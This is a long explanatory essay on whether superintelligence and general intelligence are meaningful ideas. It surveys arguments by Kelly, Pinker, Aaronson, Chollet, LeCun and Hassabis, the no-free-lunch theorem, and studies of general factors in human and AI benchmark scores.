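Most of the economists accept that "more intelligence" is a meaningful phrase and ask what it would achieve. Several well-known scientists and technologists object to the phrase itself. They think it works well enough for comparing people, but describes nothing when those who fear superintelligence apply it to machines.

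### Kelly and the ladder of minds

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, made this case for general readers. Kelly (2017) complained that technical people picture intelligence the way Bostrom draws it, as a line with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other. He said they treat it like loudness in decibels, which makes it easy to imagine an intelligence much greater than any they have known.

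Kelly thinks this line is as mythical as the ladder of evolution, on which fish climb to become reptiles and reptiles climb to become mammals. Every species alive today has an equally long line of ancestors that managed to reproduce, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody has a measurement that would settle the order. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, though it is dim in most other ways. Kelly expects AI to bring many new kinds of mind, each better than ours at something, and he would rather call them alien than smarter. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel's theory of "strange intelligence" is a later relative of this idea.)

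He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains why this doesn't follow. Playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills, yet every major-league center fielder is vastly better at it than the blogger, because they are all better at every one of those skills. A machine could be smarter than people in the same way, by being better at every mental skill, even if there is no single scale of intelligence.

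The logic is sound, but being better at everything is hard. If a coin toss decided which of two minds was better at each of ten abilities, the chance that the first would be better at all ten is 1 in 1,024. So for a machine to be better than people at everything, either the abilities must be correlated or engineers must keep working on whatever it still does badly. CITP expects something like the second, with machines gradually passing people on more and more dimensions. One commenter added that nobody has a list of what intelligence requires, as everybody does for playing center field.

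A machine might not need to outperform people at everything to be dangerous, though. Squirrels remember where they buried their acorns better than people could, but this does little to protect them when people want to cut down their trees.

Kelly's other main argument is that a mind must trade performance at particular tasks for generality. He compares a general mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs passably and none very well. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine can beat an average person at all of them.

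That is still a fair description of machines with moving parts, but it has become a poor description of machines that do mental work. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists that one model as the state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and the use of ordinary computer programs. The model also scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Kelly's trade-off is real for anyone with a fixed budget, since a company that used all its computing power on mathematics might get a model that is better at mathematics. But budgets grow, and a general model with a much larger budget can beat earlier specialized ones. Where two tasks share some of the same mental work, money spent on one also helps with the other.

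Kelly looked for evidence that AI was improving exponentially and found none. The experts he asked agreed that they had no metric for it. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularized the idea of a technological singularity, told him that each further level of ability takes exponentially more computation, so levels arrive at a steady pace. Kelly took this to mean that only the effort was growing exponentially. He also asked why the limit of intelligence couldn't be at our level or slightly above it.

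### Pinker and Aaronson

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued about these questions on Aaronson's blog in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Aaronson was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. The argument grew out of emails about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, and whether larger versions would stop making silly mistakes.

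*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) includes an essay in which Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He thought most definitions were either circular, like "smarter than humans in every way", which uses the word "smarter", or mystical, describing a power to solve any problem. He preferred to define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball play is clever, for example, depends on whether the team wants to win or lose and whether it is playing under professional or college rules. Pinker inferred that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". He expected better and better gadgets, and doubted anyone would care whether the best automatic driver was also a good babysitter.

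Pinker's definition is very close to Legg and Hutter's, but they add up an agent's success over all environments and call the total its intelligence. Pinker's conclusion also depends on the premise that a procedure good for one goal is not much use for others. That is true of a dishwasher, but a good map is useful for thousands of journeys to different places.

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence. Instead, he gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster, perhaps because it simulates his brain neuron by neuron. The real Einstein needed about a year to get from what he knew in 1904 to special relativity, and another ten to reach general relativity. The AI would find the first within hours and the second a few days later. It could be joined by sped-up copies of the mathematicians John von Neumann and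 Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen, and of Pinker himself. Aaronson thought that thousands of these minds working together would soon be the main intellectual force on earth. If so, something could deserve the name superintelligence, and the only remaining question would be one of engineering.

Pinker replied that in many areas Einstein fell short of his reputation for genius. He was weak on quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he thought only a world government could save mankind. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it submitted to world government. Pinker argued that a simulated Russell would give the same advice, but in nanoseconds.

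He also argued that speed helps little in a search that grows exponentially. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of possible theories, a scientist who works a thousand times faster can search theories only about ten bits longer. Aaronson called this a switcheroo. The simulated Einstein already has whatever let the real one ignore nearly all the wrong theories, and is faster as well. Aaronson was right, since his example wasn't about blind search.

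Pinker's point about experiments, which Kelly and others have also made, is stronger. Astronomers first tested general relativity's prediction about the bending of starlight in 1919, during an eclipse. A simulated Einstein who finished the theory in 1915 would have had to wait what felt like about 3,500 years for that eclipse.

Mathematical research doesn't require waiting for events such as eclipses, and it is where machines have since gone furthest. Aaronson predicted that by 2030 people would know much more about whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs. By mid-2026, Noahpinion reports, the best models could almost routinely solve many of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. When a model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. Some of Pinker's evidence went out of date even sooner. He had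 written that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or draft a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one.

In the second round, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson wrote that "a main crux" of the first had turned out to be whether there is any coherent concept of superintelligence. Aaronson's answer was a qualified yes, and Pinker's was a strong no.

Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, noticed a tension in Pinker's position. Pinker has long defended the g factor in people, which correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. Constantin asked whether it was so unreasonable to think that g measures something that continues well beyond anyone who has lived so far, though not to infinity.

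Pinker answered that g is real, useful for studying differences among people, and "completely irrelevant to AI". He compared it to the overall score a consumer magazine gives a car. A car with a powerful engine is likely to have good suspension and a good sound system too, so a single score is informative. But the score doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody can build a supervehicle by extrapolating it. If superintelligence meant a very high IQ, he added, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

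The digit program is a good argument against giving IQ tests to machines, because a good memory for digits is a sign of other abilities in people but not in a program. It doesn't fully answer Constantin, because Pinker lists the amount of neural tissue and the speed of neural transmission among the things that g probably reflects. Engineers can increase similar quantities in a machine. How far this helps Constantin depends largely on whether people with high g have more of something or just fewer faults. Fixing every fault in a system makes it work as well as its design allows, but doesn't give it new kinds of abilities.

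Pinker then compared superintelligence to "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision, great strength and so on, and would recognize Superman. But no single advanced physiology produces all of these abilities, and larger doses of steroids won't lead to one. Machines can fly and see with X-rays, but they use a different technology for each.

Aaronson thought Pinker was conflating two objections, that superintelligence is an incoherent concept and that it is impossible. Aaronson calls a concept coherent if we could recognize an example of it. By that test "square circle" is incoherent, but "perpetual motion machine" is coherent even though physics rules such a machine out. Pinker now seemed to be saying that superintelligence was like the perpetual motion machine, which was a more modest objection. But no law of physics obviously rules out superintelligence. The width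 of the birth canal, the need to move around and a shortage of energy all kept human brains small, and evolution never selected for skill at algebraic number theory. These facts are also a good answer to Kelly, who asked why people couldn't already be at the limit of intelligence.

Aaronson added his best-known reply in the comments. He imagined a nineteenth-century skeptic hearing about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult calculations. The skeptic could reasonably have asked why anyone would bundle such different abilities into one imaginary machine, as if the same superpower would enable them all.

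Pinker had also written to Aaronson that we are still waiting for the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners once promised. He pointed to driving, which has a simple goal and only three degrees of freedom in its output. Many companies had failed at it despite enormous incentives to succeed, and he asked readers to multiply that difficulty by everything else people do. Aaronson thought the question was one of timescale. A skeptic in 1850 would have been right to warn engineers that even one such task was very hard, but wrong to conclude that a general-purpose computer was an incoherent idea.

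The computer example shows that a list of unlike abilities doesn't prove that nothing could produce them all. It does less damage to Pinker's idea of gadgets. A computer can run any program, but people still had to write the music player and the calendar separately. For decades, general-purpose computers had a single mechanism in their hardware and something like Hanson's thousands of modules in their software. Pinker wrote in 2022 that AI's successes came from engineering aimed at particular problems, "not from developing an AI with a high IQ". That has since become hard to maintain for desk work, because single models now write programs, prove theorems and draft contracts. He was closer to the truth about driving. Noahpinion notes that long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago.

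Pinker also asked what incentive anyone would have to duplicate a whole human being. An obvious one is to save on wages. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

As Aaronson acknowledged, his thought experiments show only that superintelligence is possible, and they don't address Pinker's view of the danger. Pinker worried that treating intelligence as "wonder stuff" leads people to imagine a tool developing an alpha male's lust for domination. He expects the hazards to differ from system to system. One program might put people out of work and another might sort them unfairly, and each will need its own policies and patches, as falls, fires and drownings do. Pinker is denying unity of agency, and someone could agree with him about that while agreeing with Aaronson about everything else. Aaronson asked in return whether a tool that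 can do everything important better than we can is still just a tool.

### Chollet and the octopus

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's summary, which says that intelligence is situational and that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Chollet describes a brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and he argues that the environment, not the brain, is currently the bottleneck.

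Chollet asked readers to imagine a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubted that it would learn to control its limbs or survive more than a few days, because human brains have built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a moving head. He also said that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence. He thought an AI in isolation would be similarly limited, however good its design.

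Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He allowed that the part of the human brain that controls movement might be too specialized for an octopus's body, but said people at a console could probably learn to steer a robot octopus, as they have learned to drive cars and fly planes. As for wild children, human infants have always grown up around other humans, so evolution had no reason to make brains that could develop without company. That doesn't show that designing such a brain is impossible. Yudkowsky also pointed out that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. The Moon is very unlike the savanna, but past experience is still a guide to the future there, and people can use that.

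### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet's most sweeping argument was mathematical. He wrote that we know from the no-free-lunch theorem that there is no general intelligence. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of the theorem, which concerns search, in 1997.

Take a finite set of places to look and a finite set of values that a searcher might find there. A problem, f, is any way of assigning one value to each place. Let a and b be any two search methods that never look in the same place twice, let m be any number of looks, and let d be any sequence of m values. The theorem is:

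Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

Both sums run over every possible f. In words, if all problems count equally, every method has the same chance of turning up any given sequence of values. So by any score that depends only on the values found, all methods do equally well on average, and none beats picking places at random.

For example, if each of three boxes either holds a coin or is empty, there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and hopes to find a coin. Opening the first and second fails in the two arrangements where both are empty, and opening the first and third also fails in two. Either choice succeeds in six of the eight arrangements, and no plan can do better.

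Now suppose the world has some structure, with coins and empty boxes grouped so that there is at most one change from left to right. This rules out two arrangements, a coin only in the middle and an empty box only in the middle. Of the six that remain, opening the first and second boxes succeeds in four, and opening the first and third succeeds in five. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies, because the searcher doesn't face every possible problem equally often.

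Yudkowsky's reply centered on the fact that our world has a great deal of structure. He illustrated this with coin flips. Someone who considers every sequence of heads and tails equally likely will still give heads a 50 percent chance after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession does better. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads in a row and 1,001/1,002 after a thousand. If the coin is biased toward tails, the rule's estimates shift toward tails instead.

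This lets Yudkowsky rank predictors by how general they are. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is perfect for one kind of coin. Laplace's rule will do about as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also handle every other bias. A person is more general still, because someone who sees heads and tails alternate will predict the next flip confidently, while Laplace's rule stays near 50 percent. He ranks Solomonoff induction above people. It considers every pattern a computer program could produce and favors the shorter programs, but no real computer can run it. If a coin is fair, the more general predictors need not do much worse than someone who always says 50 percent.

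The theorem also can't support the view that intelligence is many tools, because it applies to the tools as well. A specialist chess program does no better than random moves when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky quotes Aaronson's verdict that citing the theorem to claim anything useful about the limits of AI is "not a promising sign". Chollet was right that every successful method makes assumptions about its problems, so "general" always means general over some range. How wide a range one method can cover in the actual world is a factual question that the theorem doesn't help answer.

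### Chollet's ratio and his tests

Two years after the essay, Chollet proposed a definition that is easier to test. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him as defining a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking account of what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard the tasks were to generalize to. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, he compares skill to traveling on existing roads and intelligence to building roads to new places.

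In March 2026, in posts that Noahpinion quotes, Chollet called intelligence a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly spherical. He thinks people who imagine an IQ of 10,000 are instead picturing a tower that can always be taller. He accepts that clever people aren't at the bound yet and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but he says people can get most of those from external tools.

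Such bounds do exist. Election forecasts have some irreducible error, and learning has similar limits. After 200 flips of a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, an observer with no other information will typically misjudge the coin's bias by about three percentage points, however clever the observer is.

But we can know that a bound exists without knowing how close people are to it. In 2022 Pinker pointed out that GPT-3 trained on half a trillion words, about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child is pretty good at language after three years. People evidently convert experience into skill far better than GPT-3 did, but they might still be far from the best possible ratio.

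Output also depends on more than the ratio, since companies can always run more copies of an AI. Chollet answered that groups of people with good tools can approach what AI can do in science. Smith replied that this wouldn't work for his cloud laws, the patterns too complicated for people to explain to one another.

Chollet designed his ARC tests to measure the ratio. They consist of unfamiliar puzzles that require only very basic knowledge, so a system can't do well just by having read a lot. The two people who tried the private puzzles in the first series scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. In December of that year OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's reaction that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would have to change.

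He made harder tests. At least two untrained members of the public had solved each puzzle in the second series, while the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent.

The third series consists of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and then plan. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 percent in July 2026. Two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could keep only the notes it chose to write between turns, and 99.9 percent when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's software, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize, which Chollet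 co-founded, had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

This is some of the best evidence against the idea that AI can only be a set of gadgets. Nobody built Astra for these games, and it learned them from less experience than people needed. The result also suggests that ordinary people, at least, are not near the bound. If the median player had been using close to the fewest possible actions, no machine could have used half as many.

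Efficiency, however, can also be measured in more than one way. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses about 0.07 cents' worth of electricity per game, while Astra's best run cost about $19,000. Astra is more intelligent than the human players if efficiency is measured in actions, but far less intelligent if it is measured in energy. Anyone using Chollet's definition to rank them has to decide which input matters, much as Legg and Hutter had to decide how to weight their environments.

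ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. The organization accepts general intelligence in this sense as a sensible target, although Chollet said in 2017 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He has reconciled the two positions by calling human intelligence general only "in a limited sense".

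### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks even that is too generous. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said his team at Meta avoided the term AGI because human intelligence is "quite specialized". He was blunter on a podcast that December, as he was leaving Meta. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and that our belief in our own generality is an illusion.

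LeCun's example was chess, which he said people are bad at because they don't have enough memory to explore a large tree of possible moves. They consider it a peak of human intellect only because they compare themselves with one another. Robots, he said, still can't do things that any cat can do.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would do well at every possible task. Hassabis agreed that no finite system can do that, and that any practical system has to specialize to some degree in the problems it will meet. By a general system he means one whose architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that human brains and the largest AI models both come close to this. People play chess imperfectly,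 but he found it more remarkable that they had invented chess, and Boeing 747s, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk publicly sided with Hassabis.

In reply, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that a brain with unlimited time and memory could compute anything. But real brains have limited amounts of both, so they can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". We don't notice the rest, they argue, because they fall in our blind spots. Kelly had made a similar objection in 2017, when he wrote that all computers are equivalent only if running time doesn't matter.

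A rule that gives a yes or a no for every setting of sixty on-off switches must cover 2^60 settings. Writing out a typical rule of this kind therefore takes about a billion billion bits, far more than a brain has connections. There are 2^(2^60) such rules, and people could never learn more than a vanishingly small share of them.

But nearly all these rules are patternless lists, with no description shorter than the list itself. No machine could learn them from a modest number of examples either, and nobody has any use for them. Like the appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, the argument is weak because it counts every possible problem equally. Hassabis's distinction is therefore sound, but his own standard is too easy to meet, since a cheap laptop can also compute anything given unlimited time and memory. The argument about danger depends on how many useful things a system can learn to do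 in a reasonable time, and neither man's definition measures that.

They disagreed less about the near future than their language suggested. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 both said today's large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis said existing systems were "nowhere near" it. So Hassabis could believe in general intelligence without thinking it had almost arrived.

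### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In a February 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues propose a replacement for AGI. They sort existing definitions of AGI by whether an AI must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. They then assess whether each definition is feasible, consistent and possible to test. They judge Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. They judge definitions based on what people can do inconsistent because those definitions use the word "general" for a human specialty.

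LeCun's group proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI, as the goal. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. The group measures progress by how quickly a system picks up new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, except that LeCun's group won't call it general and sees no reason to use humans as the standard.

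The group expects specialists to do best. It cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and doubts that one AI could be the best at both that task and folding laundry. Training a network on several tasks can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for the same capacity. Many large models already send different inputs to different parts of the network, which the group takes as a sign that specialization is prevailing even inside systems that look general. The group accepts Sutton's bitter lesson and grants that engineers may need to know less and less about proteins, but it argues that a system that concentrates on proteins will still have the advantage.

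That description of large models may well be correct, and it would support Hanson's view. It matters less to someone worried about what a system can do, because a collection of specialized parts can still have broad abilities, just as a hospital with hundreds of specialists can treat almost any illness.

The paper's dismissal of language models is weaker. LeCun has long argued that a model that produces text one piece at a time will drift into error. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, the chance that n steps are all correct is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1 percent, an answer of 500 steps would be entirely correct less than 1 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the system never goes back to fix one. ARC Prize describes GPT-6 Astra going back to fix its errors. In one maze game, when allowed to run its own code, it wrote a program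 to compare its predictions with what had happened.

Astra also kept compact notes on the objects and rules of each game, which ARC Prize describes as symbolic world models. LeCun has said for years that a system needs a model of the world to adapt quickly, and Astra's results support that claim. But he also thought this would require a different kind of architecture, and these games didn't require one. The games are simple and digital, so they don't test whether such a system could learn to fold laundry.

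SAI is also a strange goal to offer as a correction to people who fear superintelligence. Most of them would be alarmed by a machine that could learn to beat us at anything we do, and at useful things we can't do. Such a machine would satisfy Alexander, who asks only that intelligence be a useful bundle. SAI also comes close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, except that it concerns what a machine can learn rather than how well it already performs. LeCun is calm about AI for other reasons. He said on the podcast that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate, and he expects people to stay in charge of machines much more capable than they are.

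## Whether abilities rise together, in people and in AI models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so unity of correlation holds for people, at least for the abilities that tests measure. Researchers have since given batteries of tests to AI models, and the models' scores on different tests correlate even more strongly than people's do. But these correlations are weak evidence for unity of mechanism, because several very different kinds of mind would produce the same scores.

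### One cause or many

Spearman explained the positive manifold by a common cause. *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”* (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022) describes general intelligence in his theory as a stable trait that cannot be observed directly but gives rise to people's test scores.

There is good evidence that g is more than an accident of particular tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which separately designed test batteries gave versions of g that correlated above 0.95. Gottfredson adds that g correlates with features of the brain such as its relative size and processing speed.

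A consistent measurement needn't have a single cause, though. Two economists who track different baskets of goods will get almost the same inflation figure, even if the prices of bread and shoes rose for unrelated reasons.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this objection in 1916, using dice to produce correlations like Spearman's without any general factor. In his later theory, each mental test draws on a sample of the mind's many small "bonds", and tests correlate because their samples overlap. *A Gaggle of g's*, a history of the dispute, describes it as more a one-sided attack by Thomson than a debate, since he restated the argument for decades.

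To illustrate Thomson's idea, suppose a mind has 1,000 modules, and the quality of each varies from person to person independently of the rest. Each test uses a random 500, and a person's score is the total quality of those 500. Any two tests then share about 250 modules, which account for half the variation in each score, so the two tests correlate at about 0.5.

Suppose a psychologist gives people ten such tests and calculates the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation among people as possible. If each test has a variance of 1, the total is 10. The first component has a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, or 55 percent of the total, and the other nine have about 5 percent each. Krakauer reports that the first component typically holds 40 to 60 percent in real test batteries. So the psychologist would find a normal g factor in people whose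 minds contain nothing general. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* notes that with many modules, it hardly matters whether each test draws a fixed number of them or a coin toss decides whether each one is included.

Hanson had this possibility in mind when he remarked that modules alone could explain g. He would also be right that no single change could greatly improve such a mind, because improving one module would help with about half of all tasks, but only by a tiny amount.

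The example is less reassuring about how high ability can go. Suppose each module has an even chance of being good or bad. The average person then has 500 good modules out of 1,000, and the best person in a million has about 575. A machine with 1,000 good modules would be far more able than anyone who has ever lived, but engineers would have to get every module right.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi has defended Thomson's point in a well-known essay. The LessWrong discussion *g, a Statistical Myth* quotes his claim that the usual signs of a single common cause "actually indicate nothing of the kind". One participant said the argument would be more convincing if Shalizi offered a believable theory of thought that fit the data without anything like g.

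That is a fair request, because the modules in the example are unrealistically independent. Gottfredson lists lead, alcohol, head injuries and poor sleep among the things that impair thinking, and each probably affects many parts of the brain at once. Some of g may therefore come from causes that affect many of a person's modules together, even though none of these causes is a general ability to think.

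### Abilities that help one another grow

The psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues used equations from ecology to develop a more believable rival to Spearman's theory, called mutualism. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains the theory, in which each ability grows partly by itself and partly because other abilities have grown, much as two species can help each other thrive. For example, language helps children think, which in turn helps them learn language.

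A version with two abilities shows how this creates a correlation. Growth stops when:

vocabulary = vocabulary's own limit + 0.25 × reasoning

reasoning = reasoning's own limit + 0.25 × vocabulary

A child whose own limits for vocabulary and reasoning are both 10 ends up with about 13.3 in each. Another child has the same limit for reasoning but a limit of 14 for vocabulary, perhaps because the house is full of books, and ends up with 17.6 in vocabulary and 14.4 in reasoning. The second child reasons better only because they know more words. If the two limits vary equally among children and are unrelated, the finished abilities still correlate at about 0.47.

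In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017), Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested the idea on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took part twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started out better at reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fit these changes better than a single general factor did. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight.

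These studies followed people as they grew but didn't experimentally change anyone's vocabulary. If a larger vocabulary really improves reasoning, training one should help the other at least a little. But Gottfredson says that brain training improves only the skill practiced. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* offers defenders of mutualism a partial answer. The links between abilities can be weak, run in only one direction, and connect only some of the abilities, so a few weeks of training might have no visible effect on other abilities.

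According to Gottfredson, the abilities people use to solve unfamiliar problems decline together in later life, while vocabulary and similar knowledge stay near their peak. So even when two abilities are strongly correlated across people, one can decline more than the other as a person ages.

Each of these theories predicts positive correlations between abilities, but they differ on what would happen if someone improved one part of a mind, as AI engineers do. If Spearman was right, improving the common cause would raise every ability. If Thomson was right, there is no common cause to improve. If van der Maas is right, improving one ability would also improve others, but by less. More than a century of human test scores has not settled which theory is right, so Pinker can accept g in people and call it irrelevant to AI without contradicting himself.

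### AI models as test-takers

The same statistics work on AI if researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, were among the first to do this on a large scale. In March 2024 they took the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591.

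They used twelve tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialized knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation, versus 40 to 50 percent for people. In the module example, a correlation of 0.73 would mean that each test used nearly three-quarters of the modules.

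Ilić and Gignac use "general" as psychologists do, to describe a pattern of scores and not a level of ability. A group of programs that all scored badly could have a perfect general factor if some consistently scored better than others. Studies have also found general factors in dogs and deer. So this result supports unity of correlation, but it can't show whether AI is close to human intelligence.

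Later studies mostly agree. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor accounted for almost 70 percent, though up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. In *Benchmark correlations*, the research group Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

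Krakauer's figures are higher still. He collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, the average correlation was 0.82. For the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks in a core set, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation.

These percentages make the number of factors look more certain than it is. *ADELE technical blog* points out that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), while Ilić found only one. Ilić and Gignac had expected four groups of abilities below the general factor, but their planned model didn't give a usable result.

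### Reasons the correlations are so high

Some of the strength of the general factor in AI models comes from separate abilities improving over the same period. Suppose a company has two teams working separately, one on chess and one on translation. Its first model scores 20 on chess and 30 on translation, its second 40 and 50, and its third 60 and 70. The two abilities correlate perfectly across the three models, but only because both teams made progress between one model and the next.

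Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variation in scores on each of his five core benchmarks. When he removed the trend over time, the average correlation on them was 0.71, and the share of variation explained by the first component fell substantially, from 90 percent to 77, which is still larger than the human figure. Models that score well for their release date on one test therefore tend to do so on others.

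Size has a similar effect. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. The average correlation between scores on 19 reasoning tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once Kearns controlled for the number of parameters.

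Kearns's main result is harder to interpret. A standard analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns's preferred model instead had two large factors, which accounted for 41 and 36 percent. But Kearns got almost the same split without including size, by assuming only that scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near the bottom and top of a test and quickly in the middle. The curve a researcher chooses can therefore affect whether AI models appear to have one main ability or two.

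People who think intelligence is one thing might reply that removing the effect of size removes part of what they are talking about. If making a network larger improves nearly everything it does, then size is a common cause. This seems right, and it is one of the clearest differences between models and people, since we can't add neurons to a person. But size is a resource, like a school's budget, which can raise results in every subject even if the subjects have nothing in common.

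The choice of tests also matters. Three of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests measured specialized knowledge and correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost the same test. None of the twelve measured spatial ability, an important part of human intelligence tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes a more varied set of newer benchmarks, including tests of operating a computer and understanding video. Its first component is smaller, accounting for about half the variation, which is close to the human figure.

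Finally, the models aren't independent of one another. Many of those on Hugging Face are adjusted versions of a few originals, and removing models with similar names doesn't remove all the related ones. Companies also train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. And unlike human test-takers, new models are designed to outscore earlier ones on the same well-known benchmarks.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive. That is the safest way to interpret these percentages, which measure how closely abilities correlate across the models that companies have chosen to build.

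### The "fall" of the general factor

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a decline in how closely abilities correlate. The first component on the five core benchmarks accounted for 92 percent of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77 percent among seven models from April to September 2024. Average performance rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two groups.

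Krakauer thinks the companies had stopped training their models in the same way. In the first period they all trained larger networks on more text, so the models differed mainly in scale. Later, some companies trained models specially for code, and others had them work through long chains of reasoning before answering. If this is right, it modestly supports Hanson's view, because it means engineers can improve some abilities more than others when they try.

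But seven models is a very small sample, and bunched scores could explain at least part of the fall. As models approach full marks on a test, their scores get closer together, so chance has more influence on their ranking. Similarly, height predicts success at basketball much better among all adults than among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Krakauer's statistical check didn't confirm a second factor in any group of models. For those released after September 2024, he had only four complete sets of scores, too few for the check to work.

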